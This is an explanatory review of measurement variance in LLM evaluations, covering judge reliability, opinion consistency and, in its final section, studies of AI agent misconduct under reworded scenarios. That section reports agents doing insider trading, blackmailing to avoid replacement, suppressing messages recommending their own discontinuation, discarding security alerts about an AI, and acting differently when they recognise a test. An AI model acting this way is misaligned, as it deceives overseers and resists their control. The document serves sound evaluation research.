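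How much the models agree also depends on what they are rating. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score the question-and-answer sessions of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with analysts, on 13 measures. On average, differences between the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores, and differences in the models' strictness accounted for 33.4%. Each model scored each call only once, at temperature 0, so the remaining 32.2% combines disagreement about particular calls with any random variation that persisted at that setting.

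Measures vary widely around these averages. The last two columns below give the number of models needed for a coefficient of 0.80, calculated from the published results. This coefficient requires the text variance to be four times the error, so the number needed for ranking is 4 × leftovers / calls, rounded up. For absolute scores, strictness also counts as error.

| Measure | Calls | Strictness | Leftovers | Models needed for ranking | Models needed for absolute scores |
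|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% | 4 | 16 |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% | 9 | 28 |
| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% | 29 | about 100 |

The models agreed least on the specificity ratio, even though it had the clearest definition: the number of specific items in a text, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the number of words. The models' median counts of specific items ranged from 12 to 100, and their word counts ranged from a tenth of the true figure to more than double it. Substituting the true word count raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement therefore came from counting errors rather than from different readings of the text.

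Other disagreements were about what a measure means. In a November 2024 Best Buy call, managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call's political risk at 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen scored it at 0, though the tariffs appeared in both explanations. Rerunning either model would probably not have resolved that difference.

Newer models agree more on counting tasks. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' models on specificity ratios, which rely on counting, rose from 0.37 to 0.61, while the correlation on sentiment rose only from 0.91 to 0.92.

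### Choosing how many prompts, models and runs

The best design depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If a safety benchmark only needs to estimate the share of answers that are safe, its test items are also a source of error, because different items would have given a different share. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied this case with 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Each of three models judged every answer eight times under each of five prompts.

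Differences in the judges' strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall average, and their disagreement about particular answers added 16.7%. The main effect of prompt wording was below 0.5%, but the prompt × judge interaction was 12.4%, so rewording moved different judges' scores by different amounts. These percentages describe the error in an average, so they are not comparable with the earnings-call figures, which describe individual scores.

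Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design of five prompts, three judges and eight runs costs 120 times as much as the simplest one, but would reduce the error by only a further 5%. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variance before deciding where to spend the budget.

Adding more texts while keeping a single judge and prompt can make the results misleading. Messing also had three models judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, using five prompts. With 2,000 pairs, 95% confidence intervals calculated from one combination of judge and prompt contained the average over all 15 combinations only 78% of the time. A larger sample narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the average for that one judge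 and prompt.

### Whether the prompts are interchangeable

All these calculations treat prompts as exchangeable, meaning that they are random draws from a population of acceptable wordings. In practice, researchers have no such population to draw from and write a handful of prompts themselves. The estimated prompt component will be too small if the wordings are nearly identical, and too large if some of them change the task.

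One faulty prompt can greatly inflate the share of variance attributed to prompts. In an analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing used four prompts, and the prompt-related components together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format.

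The choice of prompts also matters for a study of creative tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times on each of ten prompts. The models wrote the texts instead of rating them, and software counted the ideas and scored their originality.

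| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, so the 36.4% for prompts does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase. Four others made only small changes to the basic prompt, such as rephrasing it or adding typing errors, and scored about the same as it did for originality.

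The run component also depends on how researchers define a score. Each response in Haase and colleagues' study contained nearly 50 ideas on average, and they averaged originality over all of them. This smooths out much of the chance variation, so the run component would probably be higher than 10.6% for single ideas.

### Whether models are a sample

Treating models as random draws is harder to justify. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two people and seven models score 120 texts by learners of Chinese. They treated the raters as a representative sample of possible raters, but four of the seven models came from OpenAI and two from Google. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

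Treating the models as fixed rather than as a random sample changes both the coefficient and its meaning. In the simulated data, the design with four prompts, three models and one run has a reliability of 0.93 if the models are a random sample. If they are fixed, it is 0.98, because rating patterns specific to those three models count as part of what the researcher wants to measure. The higher figure estimates how consistent the scores would be with new prompts and runs of the same three models, but not with other models.

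With so few models, the estimate of the variance between them is also very uncertain. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three values has a 95% confidence interval from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate. With 12 values, the interval is from half the estimate to about three times the estimate. In the simulated data, the estimated model variance is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

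The interval for the text × model component is much narrower, 0.126 to 0.191, because it draws on 120 texts. But it applies to another model only if that model would disagree with the first three about as much as they disagree with one another. Leaving out one model at a time partly checks this. In Messing's safety data, the three judge-related components made up 73% of the variance with all the judges, and between 68% and 83% after dropping any one judge.

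Estimates of how much the prompt contributes to variation can be just as uncertain. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under several types of prompt, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The type of prompt accounted for an estimated 2% of the variation in error, but the 95% interval ran from almost 0% to 58%, which is too wide to show whether the type of prompt matters.

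The formulas also assume that the models' errors are independent and so cancel when averaged. If all the models make the same mistake about a text, the analysis counts it as a real property of the text, which raises the reliability estimate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by the design-effect formula the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent models.

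*How many prompts, models, and runs?* builds a shared bias into simulated ratings to show how it can escape notice. All three models favoured longer requests, yet their averaged scores had high reliability and correlated at 0.88 with the average human score. The bias appeared only in a comparison of request length with the gap between model and human scores. For each additional standard deviation of length, the models' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the human scores.

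Hardy and Kim found signs of shared bias in real ratings. The 16 models agreed with one another more than they agreed with trained observers of the same lessons. Keeping only the ratings that all three models in a group agreed on often made the ratings worse at identifying the classes that learned more.

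## Opinions and moral choices under reworded questions

Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers can only compare a model's answers with its other answers. If a model agrees once that "the rich are too highly taxed", researchers need to know whether it answers the same way when the question is repeated, reworded or asked in another format before they can say that it holds this view.

### Indecision or sensitivity to wording

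*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The other 680 were dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother to die. Each question came in six forms, made from three templates with the two actions in either order. At temperature 1, the models answered each form five times for the clear cases and ten times for the dilemmas.

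The action likelihood is the probability that a model chooses an action, in whatever words. Scherrer and colleagues estimate it as the share of sampled answers that choose the action, then average over the six forms. They measure uncertainty with entropy. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, this is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the model always chooses the same action, 1 for an even split, and about 0.7 for an 80–20 split.

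An average of 50% can hide two very different models. One might pick each action half the time in every form. Another might always pick whichever action comes first, and so choose action 1 in three forms and action 2 in the other three. Two further measures distinguish them. The first is the average entropy within forms, which is 1 for the undecided model and 0 for the one that follows the order. The second is question-form consistency:

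consistency = 1 − average over forms of Σ p_form log₂(p_form / p_average)

The sum runs over the two actions and measures how far one form's probabilities lie from the average. For the model that follows the order, every form contributes 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so its consistency is 0. The undecided model's consistency is 1. Splitting the logarithm into two parts shows how the measures fit together:

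entropy of the averaged answers = average entropy within forms + (1 − consistency)

This is the same kind of split as the one between run and wording in benchmark scores, and it has the same weakness when there are few runs. With five answers per question form, a model that chose between two options with equal probability would appear to have an inconsistency of about 0.14, even though wording had no effect on it. That is still well below 0.4, the level at which Scherrer and colleagues call a model inconsistent.

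On the clear cases, most models chose the sensible action, but six of the smallest looked undecided. Three, from OpenAI, were fairly certain on each form of the question but changed their answers from one form to another, partly because of the order of the options. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain on every form. On the dilemmas, most models were uncertain, but GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a few others clearly favoured one option, splitting their answers about 80 to 20 on average.

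Scherrer and colleagues found it hard to interpret models that answer each form of a question with high certainty but answer inconsistently across forms. Such a model's average answer depends on which forms the researcher includes. If three quarters of the forms listed action 1 first, a model that always picks the first action listed would seem to favour action 1 by 75 to 25.

### Forced and free answers

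Some models in that survey refused to answer a few questions, so Scherrer and colleagues told them not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how this kind of pressure affects models' answers, using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test had forced them to choose one of the four.

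When not forced to choose, all ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested often failed to pick an option. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63% argued both sides, and only 6% were refusals. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the instructions worked on GPT-3.5, had almost no effect on GPT-4, and made the Llama 2 models less likely to comply.

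Röttger and colleagues then forced GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to agree or disagree with each of the 62 statements under ten slightly different wordings of the opening question. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the statements, and Mistral 7B with 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

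The models also answered differently in free text, when they were told to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice test to disagreement in the free text on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. It never changed from disagreement to agreement.

This one-sided pattern looks more like a habit in how the model answers than a change in its political leaning. Whether a switch from "agree" to "disagree" moves a model left or right depends on how the test words the statement. Röttger and colleagues report that free answers were generally more right-leaning and libertarian, but this shift may come from the wording of the statements. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrases inviting agreement made many models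 more likely to answer "Yes", and that some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining.

Overall positions were steadier than individual answers. Both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, but each moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, and limits its conclusions to positions on that test. Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend "local" claims, tied to a particular setting. Their data support the claim that GPT-3.5 lands left of centre on the test when forced to choose, but not the claim that it has a view on sex outside marriage.

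People's answers also depend on wording, so a model could have opinions and still give somewhat unstable answers. Röttger and colleagues judge models' instability to be far more extreme than people's. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) compared the two directly and found that typos and reversed answer labels affected people less than models.

### The dispute over coherent preferences

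Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences across many choices. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

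They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. The utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when such numbers predict the choices well, and the fit improved as models became more capable.

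Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, also became rare, occurring less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, because three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways and two of those are cycles.

If a model's choices contain no cycles, they follow some ranking under that question, but the ranking could be based on something as superficial as the length of each description. Two findings by Mazeika and colleagues suggest a less superficial basis. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble came close to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

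For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This method can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. When two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). A difference of 0.5 between b₁ and b₂ gives a rate of 1.6 if a is 1, but 12 if a is 0.2. A slope that low would mean that the utility changes little with the number of lives.

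In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether models' answers stay the same when the question format changes. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversed the order of the answer scale, and asked for either the number or the text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. That threshold is fairly low, since one step on a four-point answer scale is 0.333.

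In another experiment, the models chose between cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating produced the biggest shift. Khan and colleagues also changed the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. These role changes go beyond rewording, because a manager and a career coach could reasonably judge a letter differently.

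Khan and colleagues also replied directly to the claim about lives by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. A four-point scale, which forced a preference, produced a ranking of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

Both results can be correct. Someone who thinks two charities are equally good may still pick the same one every time if made to choose. A forced choice reveals whatever breaks the tie, however slight, while a neutral option lets the model treat the two as equal. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny any preference between countries when asked outright. Choosing the midpoint could also be a habit of caution. Asking a question with an obvious answer, such as one life against a thousand, would help to detect this.

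The reply covers one model and one of the claims in *Utility Engineering*, and it uses average ratings instead of exchange rates. It does not explain the low rate of preference cycles. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrow circumstances, but they undermine the inference from a forced-choice ranking to the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities more than others.

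### When consistency comes from habit

Another problem with forcing answers to yes-or-no questions is that a model that nearly always says "Yes" will look consistent. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". Their consistency rate is the share of a question's paraphrases that receive the most common answer. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all scored about 90%.

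A model that ignored the question and said "Yes" at random 90% of the time would also score 90%, so a high score can arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. Such a model would agree with itself 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so its kappa would be 0. Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated kappa between each model's answers to the original questions and its answers to the paraphrases.

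| Model | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.638 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.307 |

The first three models' answers clearly depended on the questions. The other two models' low values, despite high raw consistency, suggest that they gave the same answer to most questions. This may also explain why those two agreed with each other on 92.9% of prompts, since two unrelated models that each said "Yes" 96% of the time would agree on about 92%.

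Some of the remaining inconsistency may be reasonable. In the published example, the original question is whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase is whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden", and another is about public funding "for all citizens". Someone could think free university is fair without wanting the government to provide it. Only one person checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, correcting about 7% of them.

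### What a paraphrase check can prove

Studies of other behaviours now often include a small paraphrase check to show that their results don't depend on wording. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models misuse stored facts about a user, for example by bringing them into an unrelated conversation. A sample counts as a failure if at least one of three answers misuses a stored fact. They paraphrased 50 samples of each kind and described the failure rates as "broadly stable". On unrelated conversations, though, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 68% to 76%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 70% to 64%.

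Treating the two sets of Gemini results as independent, the standard error of the change is

√(0.68 × 0.32/50 + 0.76 × 0.24/50) = 0.089

The measured rise of 8 points has a 95% interval of about 18 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 26.

The samples were not independent, because each paraphrase had an original. Pairing each paraphrase with its original would narrow the interval if most samples gave the same result both times, because only the samples that switched would then matter. If b of n samples stopped failing and c started to fail, the standard error of the change in failure rate is √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n. A rise from 34 failures to 38 could come from 3 samples that stopped failing and 7 that started. The interval would then be 8 points plus or minus 12, which still includes zero.

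If the interval for a change includes zero, the researchers have not detected a change. To show stability they need an equivalence test, which assumes a change large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. They decide how large that change would be before seeing the results, so that they cannot choose a margin that fits. They claim stability only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The usual version uses a 90% interval, which is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against a fall of that size, though a 95% interval is stricter.

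Small checks can't pass this test with a useful margin. If both wordings produced a failure rate of exactly 70% in 50 unpaired samples each, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend 18 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 650 samples per wording. A very large study might find a change of 2 points with an interval from 1 to 3. That change would be statistically significant, but the behaviour would still count as stable under a 5-point margin.

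In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check on ProtectionBench, a set of 285 scenarios about what to attend to first. The measured behaviour is choosing a person or animal in little danger over an object that is about to be damaged. In one scenario, a dog in its waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are both out in the rain. A model rewrote every scenario, and two others rejected 23 of the rewrites, leaving 262. Four models answered each of these four times. The intervals come from a cluster bootstrap over the 34 physical situations the scenarios are based on.

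| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Li and colleagues found no statistically reliable shift, and caution that other rewordings might have an effect. They set no equivalence margin, the largest shift that would still count as stable. Given these intervals, no model would count as stable with a margin of 5 percentage points, and all except Jev would with a margin of 10. A 10-point margin is generous for DeepSeek, because its rate could fall from 15% to 5% and still count as stable.

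As on benchmarks, individual results changed even where the total did not. GLM chose the person or animal at least once in 40.1% of scenarios under both wordings. The interval for the change runs from −8.6 to +8.6, so these cannot all have been the same scenarios both times. If they had been, every resample would also have shown no change. Some of these switches are probably due to chance, but Li and colleagues did not rerun the original prompts to measure how many.

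Paraphrase checks of any size cannot distinguish a considered preference from an automatic response, because a model that always chose the living being would pass perfectly. Telling them apart requires changes to the scenario that ought to alter the answer. Li and colleagues made two such changes, in ten scenarios each. When they replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, Jev always attended to the fragile object first. When they put the person or animal in real danger, Jev always chose the living being. So although Jev tends to protect living beings that are at little risk, its choices follow the physical facts in simpler cases.

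## Misconduct by AI agents in altered versions of a scenario

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a function for sending emails or placing trades. To study misconduct, researchers write a scenario in which the agent does a simulated job and has a chance to break a rule, then run it many times and count the violations. If they use only one version of the scenario, they can't tell how much the violation rate depends on details unrelated to the rule.

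Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn released a widely used scenario of this kind in November 2023. The model trades shares for a company in danger of bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about a merger that is not yet public, and adds that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading. The model then chooses whether to buy shares based on the tip.

### Changing names, layout and wording

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, altered the text of this scenario in nine classes of variant while keeping the decision the same. Seven classes each changed one element: the name of the AI, the name of the company, the name of the manager, the name of the stock, the formatting, the names of the tools, or the wording of the messages. Another combined new wording with new tool names, and the last changed everything at once. They ran each variant 300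 times at temperature 0.7 on seven models.

| Model | Highest minus lowest violation rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 (no violations) |

Llama's rate ranged from 0% to 88.7%. Libert and colleagues attribute both extremes to changes in the company's name, but the first report of the experiment, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), gives a narrower range for name changes, from 43% for "Meridian Partners" to 88% for "Phoenix Asset Management". The 0% probably came from another kind of change. Changing only the company's name still moved Llama's rate by 45 points.

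Chance explains little of the four spreads in the table. The longer version of the first report, *minor wording changes produce major shifts in ai behavior*, reports 36 variants. If all 36 had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 12 percentage points on average, far less than any of those spreads. Temperature also had a large effect. On the original text, DeepSeek's rate rose from 5.3% at temperature 0 to 53.3% at 0.6.

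To compare the nine classes of change, Libert and colleagues used Cramér's V. It measures how strongly an outcome depends on the variant, from 0 (the same rate in every variant) to 1 (the variant decides the outcome completely). With two possible outcomes and equally many runs per variant,

V = √(variance of the violation rates / (p̄(1 − p̄)))

where p̄ is the average rate. Llama's rates under four company names were 77.3%, 53.0%, 43.0% and 88.3%. Their average is 65.4% and their variance 0.033, so V = √(0.033/0.226) = 0.38. The square of V is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between variants, here 15%. It is the same kind of share as the wording component of a benchmark score.

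Across the four models that broke the rule, V averaged 0.11 to 0.16 for changes to the names of the tools, stock, AI and manager, 0.20 to 0.25 for changes to company names and formatting, and above 0.53 for new wording, alone or combined with other changes. Libert and colleagues call the middle group moderate, using cut-offs of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.29 for weak, moderate and strong effects, but those cut-offs suit tables with more outcomes. For two outcomes, the customary cut-offs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. By those, changing company names or formatting has a weak effect on average, and changing the wording still has a strong one.

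Some of the wording effect may come from changes in meaning. In the published example, a "surprise merger announcement" that will make the stock "skyrocket" becomes "a major acquisition" after which the stock "should jump significantly". The second wording implies a slightly smaller gain, which could reasonably make a model less likely to act on it. Name changes do not have this problem.

V is undefined for Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS because they had no violations, so the average rate and the variance are both 0 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. A V of 0 would instead mean that the variants had no measured effect on a behaviour that sometimes occurred. Wording could still affect a model that showed no violations. Its true rate could be one in a million under one wording and one in ten thousand under another, and 300 runs of each would almost certainly show no violations in either.

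### How much zero violations can prove

What a record of zero does provide is an upper bound on the true rate. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent shows no misconduct in 300 runs, its true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

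Libert and colleagues report that the three models committed no violations "across all 27,000 perturbed trials", but do not say whether this figure is per model or the combined total. Running 36 variants 300 times each would give 10,800 trials per model and 32,400 in total. Neither number matches, but 27,000 is much closer to the total, which suggests about 9,000 trials per model. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the violation rate of 3/9,000, or one in 3,000 runs. If each model had 27,000 trials, the bound would be one in 9,000.

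Both bounds are too optimistic for the scenario in general, because 300 runs of one variant are not independent evidence about other variants. At 300 runs each, 9,000 trials cover only 30 variants. If every possible variant either always triggers a violation or never does, the researchers have made only 30 observations, and up to about 10% of variants could trigger one.

The right figure probably lies between these extremes. In the four models that broke the rule, a V of 0.53 for wording implies a correlation of about 0.28 between runs of the same variant. With that correlation, the design effect makes 9,000 trials equivalent to about 106 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.8%. The correlation has to be estimated from other models because data with no violations contain no information about it.

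### Varying details that ought to matter

Researchers alter a scenario for two reasons. They vary irrelevant details and average the results to get a violation rate that depends less on one author's choice of names and phrases. They also vary details that ought to matter, to learn which ones affect the behaviour. A large shift counts against the model's reliability when the details are irrelevant, but may be sensible when they ought to matter.

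Libert and colleagues do both in their main experiment, which covers nine models and three new scenarios. In one scenario, a technical support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of its cost. The price difference rises in five steps from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension. Each step has five paraphrases, each run 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of recommending the upgrade fell, as one would hope, from 96% of runs at the lowest step to 2% at the highest.

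For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing shifted the rate of choosing a given action by more than 50 points at some step of at least one scenario, though it should have had no effect. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both actions in these dilemmas are defensible, so the shifts are not between obedience and misconduct. They do show that a rate measured under one wording can be almost useless for predicting the rate under another.

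In *Agentic Misalignment*, an earlier study of 16 models, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed agents in simulated companies where the agents could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid replacement. They varied two relevant details, whether the agent was under threat and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's. Libert and colleagues report that changing an irrelevant detail, by calling the agent "the AI system" instead of using its name, affected blackmail more than removing the explicit goal conflict did.

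Such comparisons are prone to bias when misconduct is rare. Suppose researchers rewrite a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misconduct. They have selected a text that works particularly well with the threat in it, partly by luck, so almost any change would probably lower the rate. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, call this circular analysis. They faced the same problem because their first scenarios produced almost no misconduct. To reduce the bias, they tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of details and randomly chosen models.

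Järviniemi and colleagues ended up with 11 environments, several of them variations on one story. In one group, an assistant selects workplace messages for a chief executive to see, and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another environment, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models at temperature 1, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each run contained the behaviour in question.

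They varied 12 factors independently of one another. They call six of them strategic, because these affect whether misconduct would serve the agent's ends:

- whether the agent has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with the humans' goals
- whether the agent faces replacement or a similar threat
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the misconduct would work
- whether anyone can read its reasoning

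The other six are instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the agent's reasoning.

### Estimating the effect of each factor

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the results:

P(misconduct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

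Here b is a baseline for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of the value chosen for one factor. The formula is easier to read as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Adding c to the sum multiplies the odds by e^c, so a c of 0.69 doubles them, raising a rate of 5% to 9.5% and a rate of 50% to 67%. Odds suit rare behaviour because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are 4 percentage points.

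The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as the data come in. For b, the starting range is a normal distribution with a mean of −3, equivalent to a rate of 4.7%, and a standard deviation of 3. For each c, it is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the method starts by assigning a 95% probability that a factor value multiplies or divides the odds by less than about seven.

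Four factors had the largest effects: a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted the regression separately to each model and environment. In these fits, 92% of the significant effects of a stated goal or a goal conflict were increases in misconduct. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that models weigh consequences. But the texts conveyed this factor more subtly than threats and conflicts, so the models may have overlooked it.

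Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much the strategic factors explain as a group by comparing how well the regression predicts the results with and without them. For example, if the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100, then the strategic group adds 60 units when included before the others and 50 when included after them. Its share is the average, 55 of the 100 units, or 55%. In the real data, the strategic group's share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%.

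The transcripts weaken the result on goal conflict. The effect was greatest in Claude 4.5 models, largely because of one environment in which a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the goals conflicted, these models often asked the user for clarification before sending the email, and the judge counted this as misconduct, so a factor's large effect on measured behaviour need not reveal a bad motive. After Järviniemi and colleagues removed the four environments with the most debatable definitions of misconduct, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

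Järviniemi and colleagues also found that minor changes, such as rephrasing the user's instructions, had almost no effect. The 88.7-point spread for Llama does not necessarily contradict this, because the insider-trading experiment rewrote the whole story and reported the most extreme variants for each model, which produces bigger numbers than averaging the effect of one small edit. Averages can also hide shifts in opposite directions. For instance, adding irrelevant material increased misconduct in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

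### When the model recognises a test

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS showed no misconduct, perhaps because they reliably avoid insider trading, or perhaps because training taught them to recognise this published scenario and refuse. Libert and colleagues could not tell which, because every variant kept the same recognisable structure. Testing more paraphrases would not settle the question, however many times each was run.

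Familiarity with a test does not necessarily improve behaviour, though. In a follow-up experiment, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, researchers at Aithos, the foundation where Libert and colleagues work, wrote 200 versions of the insider-trading story at four different lengths and ran each 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 again committed no violations. Llama 3.3 broke the rule in more than 85% of runs on the published text but almost never on much shorter versions, and Qwen 3's rate fell from about 31% to nearly zero. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a summary of the experiment, points out that this is the reverse of what training against the published scenario should produce.

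Aithos suspects that the published story entered the training data and made the misconduct more likely. But some older models whose training data predate the story also behaved worst when the scenario was near its original length. Much shorter versions may leave out some of the pressure on the agent, which would reduce violations even in models that had never seen the story.

A model's recognition that a scenario is artificial can bias the measured violation rate in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two cases. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do in reality, which would make the measured rate too high. A model that realises researchers are testing its alignment may behave better than usual, which would make the rate too low.

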